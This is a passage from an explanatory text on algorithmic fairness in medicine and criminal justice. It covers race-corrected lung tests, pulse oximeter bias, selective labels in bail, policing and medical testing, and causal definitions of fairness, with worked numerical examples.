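Lung tests have also been corrected for race. The patient blows into a tube, and software compares the volume of air with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Black people in the reference samples had lower average volumes, so US laboratories commonly lowered the expected value for Black patients by 10% to 15%. Plaisime (2023) observes in *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* that such corrections overestimate Black patients' lung function.

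Suppose a Black and a white patient each exhale 3.0 litres. If the expected value is 4.0 litres for the white patient and 3.4 for the Black patient, the white patient scores 75% of the expected value and the Black patient 88%. With a cut-off of 80%, only the white patient is recorded as impaired. Poverty, polluted air and poor nutrition in childhood can all reduce lung capacity. If these conditions lowered the Black average in the reference samples, the correction treats the resulting damage as normal for Black people.

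In 2024 James Diao and colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States adopted a race-neutral lung-function equation from 2022. The number of Black people classified as having lung impairment without airway obstruction would rise by 141%, while the number of white people given that classification would fall by 69%. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. More Black applicants could also fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well.

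### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines light through it and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying from the amount of light absorbed. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which causes measurement bias. Unlike the kidney equation, which treated Black patients differently by design, an oximeter applies the same calculation to everyone but makes different errors in different groups.

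In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other. The blood tests measure oxygen directly. They had records for 1,609 of their own patients and for 8,392 intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals. The doctors counted how often the blood test showed oxygen below 88%, which is dangerously low, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%.

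| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

In both sets of data, the oximeter missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and circulatory condition left them almost unchanged, at 11.4% and 3.6%, so those variables do not explain the gap. The exact rates may not apply to patients in general, because doctors order arterial blood tests mainly for patients they are worried about.

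The Michigan doctors used recorded race as a rough guide to skin colour, but more recent studies assessed skin tone itself. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that oximeters in a San Francisco intensive care unit often read too low, but less so in patients with darker skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) covers 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and five oximeter models that the National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. These models gave higher readings for darker skin. The BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* notes that errors may lead doctors to miss low oxygen in people with dark skin and to give people with light skin treatment they do not need.

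### Delayed treatment for COVID-19

During the pandemic, hospitals used oxygen thresholds to decide who should get the drugs remdesivir and dexamethasone, so a reading one or two points too high could delay treatment. *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem at five hospitals. At any given time, staff were 29% less likely to recognise eligibility in Black patients than in white patients, and 23% less likely in Hispanic patients. When staff did eventually recognise a Black patient's eligibility, the median delay was one hour. However, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate arterial oxygen levels that nobody had measured.

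The follow-up by Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023), used actual blood tests from 186 hospitals. It defined a missed need for treatment as an oximeter reading of at least 94% when arterial oxygen was below 94%. The odds of a missed need were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for white patients, after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and the severity of COVID-19. Patients with a missed need got their drugs after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for the others, and their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high.

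Once the researchers accounted for the missed readings, race was no longer significantly associated with the time to treatment or with readmission. This fits the idea that oximeter error mediates the relationship between race and delay. A wrong reading seems to do similar harm to patients of any race, but Black patients get more wrong readings. The true effect may be larger than these figures because the analysis included only patients who eventually had the blood test that exposed the error.

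*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* reports a similar pattern among 748 adults with COVID-19 whom staff at a British hospital moved to intensive care. Oximeter readings at transfer were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial oxygen saturation was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-race patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. If staff based transfers partly on the oximeter, they waited until patients in the last two groups were sicker than white patients.

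The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covers 87,971 patients, links hidden low oxygen to higher mortality, but severe illness may both raise the risk of death and make readings less accurate. Fawzy and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths in the 186 hospitals they studied. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, finds that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal harm.

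The error can also affect other diagnoses. Doctors grade sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens, partly by counting drops in the oximeter reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that when researchers defined breathing events by airflow, this method identified roughly 20% fewer of them in Black participants than in white participants. A Black patient could therefore get a milder diagnosis than a white patient with the same breathing.

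### What the US regulator asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in February 2021 that skin pigmentation, among other factors, can make oximeters inaccurate. Its existing guidance, from 2013, accepted tests on as few as ten people, provided at least two had dark skin. Yet only a quarter of the summaries of oximeters cleared since then mention testing on diverse skin tones, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review.

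In January 2025 the FDA proposed much stricter tests. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 paired readings, with at least a quarter of the participants in each of three skin-tone groups. Manufacturers may instead use another approach that satisfies the law, and the document is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

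### Whether a risk model should include race

The kidney and lung formulas are now standard examples in a wider argument for removing race from clinical calculations. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warned that race corrections may direct more attention and resources to white patients than to minority patients. But removing race can have the same effect when the other inputs are less reliable for one group.

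Suppose a clinic uses family history to predict a cancer. It has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, and 200 in each group have an affected relative. Those patients have a 4% risk of the cancer, and the rest have a 1% risk. The clinic recorded the affected relatives of all 200 white patients but of only 100 of the 200 Black patients, perhaps because doctors asked Black patients less often.

| Patients with no family history on record | Number | Cancers | Actual risk | Prediction without race |
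|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 8 | 1.00% | 1.18% |
| Black | 900 | 12 | 1.33% | 1.18% |

A blank record is less reassuring for a Black patient, because 100 of the 900 have an unrecorded affected relative. A model without race has to give all 1,700 people the same risk estimate, which is too high for the white patients and too low for the Black patients. If the clinic offers screening above 1.25%, it will offer none to these Black patients under that model. A model with race would estimate their risk at 1.33%, and the clinic would offer screening to all of them.

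Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a similar pattern in data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Black participants were more likely than white participants not to know their family history and less likely to report a relative with colorectal cancer, although they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of developing colorectal cancer within ten years among white participants, but with no difference in the odds among Black participants.

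The researchers then compared two models that used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits. One also included race and let the weight of family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. When race was added, Black participants made up 74% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66%, which could give more Black people access to screening.

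Including race only slightly improved the ranking of individual patients. A common measure of how well a model separates people who develop a disease from those who do not, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. Poor records cannot explain the whole shift. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants, and Zink and colleagues think that unequal screening, access to care and environment also contributed. Their results held when they adjusted for education, income and insurance. The study provides stronger evidence that including race improved the predictions than that family history was the reason.

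Sara Khor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after treatment. The model that left out race and ethnicity made less reliable predictions for minority patients and wrongly classed more of them as low-risk.

These results depend on an accurately measured outcome. Zink and colleagues combined surveys, cancer registries and death records, and checked that other ways of defining a cancer case gave similar results. Adding race can do harm when the outcome is biased. In the earlier example of groups C and D, including group membership would lower D's predicted risk from 6% to 4%, further below the true rate of 10%. The same can happen when a model predicts cost instead of illness, or when doctors order fewer tests for one group.

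So race is most useful as an input when the outcome is reliable, the other inputs are worse for one group and the model is applied to a population like the one in the data. The kidney coefficient failed the last condition in Africa and Europe. Even an accurate race adjustment gives every member of a group the same correction, so it is a poor substitute for measuring what varies between individuals. For kidneys, laboratories can measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does. Mohottige and colleagues report that an equation combining the two markers performed better than one using either alone. For family history, a clinic can ask every patient the same questions and treat "don't know" as a separate answer from "no".

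Hospitals that remove race from a formula still need to record patients' race to check whether the formula makes larger errors for one group. Fierce Healthcare's *Excluding race and ethnicity data makes algorithm bias worse* describes researchers who make this case. They recommend asking patients directly, or estimating race from surnames and addresses when asking is impossible. The North Carolina insurance data showed that such estimates can distort the gap an auditor is trying to measure.

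## 2015 onward: learning from records that earlier decisions produced

A clinical model can only use race safely if the outcome it learns from is accurate for every group. Many recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions, so a model trained on them learns about those decisions as well as about people. A patient may have survived because of the treatment a doctor chose, and an arrest requires an officer to be present. Similarly, COVID-19 test results depend on who was tested, and findings of welfare fraud depend on who was investigated.

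### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The model that rated asthma patients as low-risk came from a mid-1990s US project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

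Nobody could see what the networks had learned, but another system in the project produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

The hospital recorded deaths correctly, but its records showed asthma patients' risk with intensive care rather than their risk at home. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. The hospital needs the 25% figure to decide whom to send home, but its records contain only the 5%, which makes asthma patients look safer than the others. If almost every asthma patient received intensive care, no analysis of those records can reveal the higher figure.

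The researchers knew several ways to patch the networks. They could delete asthma from the inputs, but wheezing and chronic lung disease would remain and might carry the same information. They could also relabel asthma patients as deaths, but that would count receiving care as dying. They worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them see the weight on asthma and change it.

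Caruana and colleagues later applied a more accurate type of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 11% had died. It has the form

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that doctors can inspect and redraw. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. Doctors can correct these curves, but they need medical knowledge to choose the right values because the data do not contain them.

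The model also rated patients as lower-risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage. The dataset recorded a missing measurement as zero, and doctors probably skipped the test for patients who looked healthy. If doctors overlook kidney trouble more often in one group, this coding will make that group look healthier than it is.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

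Police records show which crimes the police know about. Lum and Isaac examined what happens when software uses these records to decide where officers should patrol in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys estimate drug use without depending on the police.

The researchers combined a national drug-use survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters of neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Most people in those neighbourhoods were poor and not white.

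Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. They used it to predict drug crime in each square of a city grid for every day of 2011, and counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced this targeting at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the algorithm did not use race and estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

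In a further simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's crime predictions became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that it uses crime reports, not arrests. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), gives the researchers' replies. Their data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. Critics also pointed out that people do not always take drugs at home, which is where the study's estimates place them. The researchers replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors.

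These replies support the finding that drug records are skewed, but records of other crimes may not be skewed to the same degree. Burglary victims have more reason to call the police than drug users do, so burglary records may be closer to the truth. Field experiments in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols directed by an algorithm and control patrols. That suggests the algorithm did not worsen existing disparities there, but it does not show whether either set of patrols matched where crime occurred.

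### How patrols confirm themselves

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed the feedback mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In a simplified example, a city has 100 patrols a week and two districts, North and South. A patrol finds a crime 50% of the time in North and 40% of the time in South, so a fair split would give North 56% of the patrols. The police begin with an even split, then each week the software divides patrols in proportion to the crimes found the week before.

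| Week | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's share of patrols | 50% | 56% | 71% | 88% | 99% |

In week 1, officers find 25 crimes in North and 20 in South, which leads to the correct split of patrols in week 2. But North then has more patrols as well as slightly more crime, so its share of the crimes found rises. By week 20, South appears from the records to have almost no crime.

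If both districts had the same amount of crime, an initial imbalance in patrols would never correct itself. A city that began with 60% of its patrols in North would find 60% of its crime there every week.

Ensign and colleagues distinguish these discovered crimes from those that residents report, and show that reports weaken the feedback but cannot remove it. If residents report 50 crimes a week in North and 40 in South, wherever the patrols go, North's share of patrols settles at 58%. With only 10 reports in North and 8 in South, it settles at 68%.

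Their remedy changes only the data fed into the software. In the example, analysts could divide each district's finds by the number of patrols sent there. The result is 0.5 for North and 0.4 for South however the police allocate their patrols, so the split stays at 56% and 44%. This works only while both districts still get some patrols.

### Defendants whom judges keep in jail

US judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Many consult tools that predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use these tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

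A court finds out whether a prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant. The court's labels are therefore selective, like those from police frisks, which exist only for people whom officers decided to frisk. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Judges, like police officers, also act on information that isn't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

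Suppose groups E and F each have 1,000 defendants, and a tool correctly predicts the outcomes of 80% of the released defendants in each group.

| | Released | Accuracy among the released | Overall accuracy if the tool is wrong about everyone in jail | Overall accuracy if the tool is right about everyone in jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 900 | 80% | 72% | 82% |
| Group F | 500 | 80% | 40% | 90% |

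The tool looks equally accurate for both groups, but its overall accuracy could be 42 percentage points lower for F than for E, or 18 points higher.

Measures of fairness can mislead in the same way. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results overall. One measure they consider is equality of opportunity, which here means that judges release the same share of safe defendants in each group. Suppose each group has 800 safe defendants, and judges release 720 of them in E (90%) but only 400 in F (50%). An analyst who looks only at released defendants will always find that judges released 100% of the safe ones in both groups, because the safe defendants who were detained are missing from the data.

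Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in the predictions can create a new gap. If an analyst wants to compare the share of safe defendants in E and F, Valdrighi and colleagues' formula becomes

measured gap = true gap + (jailed share of E × error for E) − (jailed share of F × error for F)

The error is the predicted share of safe people among jailed defendants minus the true share. In the example, 80% of each group is safe, so the true gap is zero. If the analyst predicts that only 60% of the jailed defendants are safe, the error is −20 points for both groups. The measured gap is then 0.1 × (−20) − 0.5 × (−20) = 8 points, and group F looks more dangerous only because judges jailed more of its members.

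The researchers also simulated lending to study how such errors develop over time. In the simulation, an applicant's credit score rises after repayment, falls after default and stays the same after a refusal. They measured the gap between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants who got loans. Four existing algorithms left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points. The researchers' own algorithm, which accepts some applicants whose creditworthiness is uncertain to learn about people it would otherwise reject, reduced the gap to 3 points. The lender, who began with 1,000 units of money, did worse financially under this algorithm, which scored 1,246 for financial performance, compared with about 1,625 for the others.

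Similar simulations of bail and school admissions gave weaker results. The new algorithm's gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was 5 points, compared with 6 to 13 for the four others. In school admissions, it left a gap of 12 points, and no algorithm met the target of 5. The researchers acknowledge that deploying a policy to learn from it may be unacceptable where the stakes are high. A court would be experimenting on the public if it released defendants it was unsure about in order to improve its data.

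### Narrowing down the missing outcomes

The accuracy ranges for E and F are called bounds, and they hold no matter what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They may be too wide to show whether a tool is fair, but an analyst can sometimes still prove that another rule is better. This matters in US employment law, where even a justified practice is illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

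Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to make this comparison. They assume that the existing rule is right about everyone whose outcome is missing, then check whether an alternative still does better. Suppose the two rules disagree about 100 defendants, of whom judges released 80. The alternative is right about 60 of those 80, and the existing rule is right about the other 20. Even if the existing rule is also right about all 20 defendants in jail, it is right about only 40 in total, compared with 60 for the alternative.

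They require the alternative to be more accurate in both groups. It must also not widen the gap between the groups in how often the rule makes a given decision, such as detention. This gap is known exactly because it does not depend on anyone's later behaviour. If the existing rule fails their test, the researchers can construct a single alternative that beats it for every possible set of missing outcomes. The method requires some good and some bad recorded outcomes for every kind of case. Their October 2026 draft contains only theory, and they are still developing software and applications to real data.

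Differences between decision-makers can narrow the bounds further. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, list this among the existing ways to correct for selective labels. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges, so the two groups are similar. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 reoffend or miss court. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 160 do.

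The strict judge's records alone put the number who would fail if everyone were released between 90 and 490. The lenient judge's records narrow this range to between 160 and 360. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then about 70 of the 200 extra defendants released failed, or 35%.

An analyst can use the same records to test a prediction tool. The tool picks 200 defendants to jail from the 800 the lenient judge released, and the analyst counts the failures among the remaining 600. If there are fewer than 90, the tool would have done better than the strict judge while releasing as many people. The records don't show whether the 200 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have failed if released.

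### Patients whom nobody tested

Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors do not test everyone, but researchers commonly label untested patients healthy instead of treating their outcomes as unknown. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to everyone else. In many models for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the definition of a case depends partly on laboratory results, so an untested patient cannot count as one.

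Chang and colleagues, whose account of the resulting feedback loop appeared earlier, set out the problem in a causal graph with five variables:

- A is the patient's group.
- X is the recorded information about the patient, such as symptoms.
- T is whether a doctor orders the test.
- Y is whether the patient has the disease.
- Ỹ is the label, which is positive only if the patient has the disease and a doctor tests for it.

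Arrows run from A and X to T, from X to Y, and from both T and Y to Ỹ. The group may also affect X or Y. The researchers assume that X includes every direct cause of the disease and, for simplicity, that the tests are always right.

They define disparate censorship as a difference in the overall testing rate, P(T = 1), between groups. Undertesting, by contrast, takes account of each patient's risk, r. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

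∫ max(0, P₀(T = 1 | r) − P₁(T = 1 | r)) dr > 0

The integral adds up every risk level at which doctors test group 1 less often.

Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur without the other. Suppose doctors test 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients in two groups. If half of the first group and one-fifth of the second are high-risk, doctors will test 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. This is disparate censorship, but neither group is undertested relative to the other, because patients at the same risk are tested at the same rate. Now suppose a third group is 80% high-risk, and doctors test only 60% of its high-risk patients and 10% of its low-risk patients. Its overall testing rate is also 50%, so comparing it with the first group's overall rate would not reveal the undertesting.

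### When undertesting distorts a model

Chang and colleagues asked when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. They measured the difference in AUC between the groups. They also compared how often a sick patient from group 0 ranks above a healthy patient from group 1 with how often a sick patient from group 1 ranks above a healthy patient from group 0.

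They considered three settings. In one, the groups have the same mix of inputs and the same risk for each input, so undertesting creates no gap, as in the earlier example of C and D. The other two are more realistic.

In one case, patients with the same inputs face the same risk, but the mix of inputs differs between groups. Suppose two groups, G and H, each contain 1,000 patients with either moderate or severe symptoms.

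| | Moderate symptoms | Severe symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in G | 800 | 200 |
| Patients in H | 200 | 800 |
| True risk in both groups | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded risk if doctors test all of G and a random 25% of H | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Recorded risk if doctors test all of H and a random 25% of G | 4.0% | 17.0% |

When doctors undertest H, the high-risk group, they miss most of the cases with severe symptoms. A model trained on these records will rank moderate symptoms as more dangerous than severe ones. If a hospital follows up the 1,000 patients with the highest scores, it will reach 100 of the 300 sick patients, including 20 of the 180 in H. With accurate records, it would have reached 200, including 160 in H. Undertesting G also hides cases but leaves the ranking correct.

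Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for doctors who test patients above a risk threshold. With enough data, no performance gap arises if the threshold is at least as high for the low-risk group as for the high-risk group, or if undertesting misses no cases. They assume that the inputs separate sick from healthy patients perfectly and that risk scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group.

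In the remaining setting, the groups have the same mix of inputs, but the same inputs imply different risks. Women's heart attacks, for instance, can have different symptoms from men's. A model that is given each patient's group can still rank patients correctly if, within each group, doctors are more likely to test those at higher risk. But if doctors look for men's symptoms in women, they will miss women whose symptoms are serious but unfamiliar, and the model will learn that those symptoms are harmless.

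The researchers checked these results on simulated patients with ten inputs each. They trained models on the biased labels and compared the predictions with the true labels. A patient was sick if a risk score reached 5. When doctors tested everyone in both groups who scored 5 or more, the models performed almost equally well for the two groups. The performance gap grew as the researchers raised the high-risk group's testing threshold towards 7. When they raised the low-risk group's threshold instead, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly every case in that group. A small performance gap can therefore occur despite severe undertesting. In the simulations where patients with the same inputs had different risks depending on their group, the gap widened as the groups' risk patterns diverged.

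Chang and colleagues also looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of medical records from a Boston hospital. It covered 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of the nine tests examined, including the arterial blood test that exposes errors in pulse oximeters. This does not prove undertesting, because the researchers did not compare patients at equal risk.

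### When weighting works and when it fails

If doctors' decisions to test depend only on recorded information, analysts can correct for missing tests by weighting the tested patients. In the example of G and H, doctors test a random quarter of H, so each tested patient in H counts as four patients. The doctors find 5 cases with moderate symptoms and 40 with severe symptoms, and multiplying by four gives the true totals of 20 and 160.

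Ulichney and Coston use this idea to estimate how accurate a model will be in a new hospital. They give more weight to patients who were unlikely to be tested and to those who resemble the new hospital's patients. They also predict the model's error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

They applied their method to a database of over 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. In tests with simulated outcomes, where they knew the right answer, it was generally less biased than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. They then used real outcomes to estimate a model's error in predicting a marker of heart failure. At two hospitals, their estimates were much higher than the unadjusted figures. One of these hospitals had younger patients and more African American patients than average. The true error is unknown because doctors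 had not tested every patient.

Weighting fails if doctors act on information that is missing from the data. Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that influenced both testing and outcomes, and every method they tried became less accurate as the factor grew stronger.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that such information can even reverse a model's ranking. They studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack. Doctors can confirm the syndrome only with an invasive test, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Some forms of the syndrome do not show up on an ECG, so doctors also consider symptoms and blood tests.

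Suppose doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. If the ECG is normal, they test 90% of sick patients, who tend to have other warning signs, but only 10% of healthy ones.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 sick (10%) | 300 of 1,000 sick (30%) |
| Tested patients | 90 of 180 sick (50%) | 270 of 900 sick (30%) |
| Untested patients | 10 of 820 sick (1%) | 30 of 100 sick (30%) |

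A model trained on the tested patients associates a normal ECG with higher risk than an abnormal one, although the opposite is true among untested patients. Testing is a collider because the ECG and the other warning signs both influence who gets tested.

Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on patients who had the invasive test at a US hospital. The models predicted which of them would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which patients had neither the invasive test nor a stress test. The models' AUCs for predicting a major heart problem or death within 30 days were only 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

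The models' performance depended heavily on the outcome they were trained to predict. Using data from a Chinese hospital, the researchers trained separate models for different forms of the condition and applied them to the same untested US patients. Models for three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. A model for unstable angina, which an ECG often misses, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk under that model, 34.3% had a major heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. These events can have other causes, so they are an imperfect measure of missed disease.

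In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chance of being tested prevented it, but required information that the model lacked. They recommend predicting forms of disease that the model's inputs can reveal, and checking the model on untested patients against outcomes that do not depend on the original test.

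## 2017–2018: fairness defined by cause and effect

Analysts can sometimes recover outcomes that earlier decisions left out of the records. But even complete and accurate records do not show why two groups differ, and the reason can affect whether a decision is fair. In 2017 and 2018, several research teams proposed definitions of fairness that require a causal graph as well as data.

### Identical records with different causes

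Most earlier definitions of fairness used only observed rates. Demographic parity requires a favourable decision to be equally common in every group. Equalized odds requires this separately for each true outcome, for example once among borrowers who would repay and again among those who would default.

Suppose that a bank's records show these averages.

| | Schooling | Income | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
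| Citizens | 14 years | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Foreign nationals | 12 years | $21,000 | $14,500 |

With money in thousands of dollars, and "foreign" equal to 1 for foreign nationals and 0 for citizens, two equations describe the records:

income = 2 + 2 × schooling − 5 × foreign

limit = 0.5 × schooling + 0.5 × income − 2 × foreign

Two different histories could have produced these records. The foreign nationals may have finished school before they moved. Schooling is then a confounder, because their country of birth influenced both their schooling and their nationality. Or they may have grown up in the bank's country, where schools pushed foreign pupils out early, which makes schooling a mediator. Every measure based on observed rates has the same value in both cases, but the bank passes on discrimination by schools only in the second.

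In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that observed rates can fail in this way even for the best possible predictor. A hiring example has the same structure as their abstract proof. In one world, group membership affects a test score, and the score determines how likely someone is to do the job well. In a second world, group membership affects job performance directly, performance affects a manager's rating, and the score is that rating plus a bonus for belonging to the favoured group. With carefully chosen numbers, both worlds produce the same data, and the score is the best predictor in both. An employer who relies on the score is using a real qualification in the first world but partly rewarding group membership in the second.

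### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues define discrimination using the causal graph. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute affects it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

Suppose the bank deletes nationality from its formula, and a regulator accepts income as a resolving variable but not schooling. If schools pushed foreign pupils out early, arrows run from nationality to schooling and from schooling to the credit limit, so the bank's decisions show unresolved discrimination. If the foreign nationals finished school abroad, no arrow runs from nationality to schooling, and the same decisions show no unresolved discrimination.

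This definition treats every path from the attribute as suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a more permissive one, which objects only to paths through a proxy. Here a proxy is a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as a person's name, that should not affect the decision. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

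P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The term do(P = p) means setting the proxy P to the value p, as when a researcher changes the name on a CV, instead of selecting people who already have that name. The definition is appealing partly because researchers can change a proxy such as a name but cannot assign a person a different race.

Deleting the proxy does not always remove its influence. Suppose referees rate applicants with foreign-sounding names 3 points lower because of the name, and nationality lowers the ratings by another 2 points in other ways. An employer who hides the names but uses the ratings still passes on the 3-point penalty. For linear models, the researchers propose subtracting the proxy's effect, which here means adding 3 points to the ratings of applicants with foreign-sounding names. The employer therefore needs to see the names to cancel their influence. Adding 5 points,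 the full gap an analyst would see in the data, would also cancel the 2-point effect that does not come from the name.

Other researchers use the term differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares definitions based on correlations, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that none is clearly right.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a particular person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded information, U the unrecorded background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

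P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, whose real group is a and whose recorded information is x. The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst changes the person's group to a′ and lets everything that depends on the group change too.

If schooling is a confounder, the calculation for a foreign national with 12 years of schooling and an income of $23,000 has three steps.

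1. Infer the background factors. The income equation predicts $21,000, so something unrecorded, perhaps talent or luck, adds $2,000.
2. Change the person's nationality to citizen in the equations.
3. Recalculate. The person's income would be $28,000, and the bank's limit would be $20,000.

The table compares three rules the bank could use for this person.

| Rule | Actual limit | Limit if the person were a citizen |
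|---|---|---|
| The bank's formula | $15,500 | $20,000 |
| The same formula without the nationality term | $17,500 | $20,000 |
| No nationality term, and $5,000 added to foreign nationals' incomes | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Only the last rule is counterfactually fair. It depends on schooling and the unexplained $2,000, and nationality affects neither. Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction based only on such factors is counterfactually fair.

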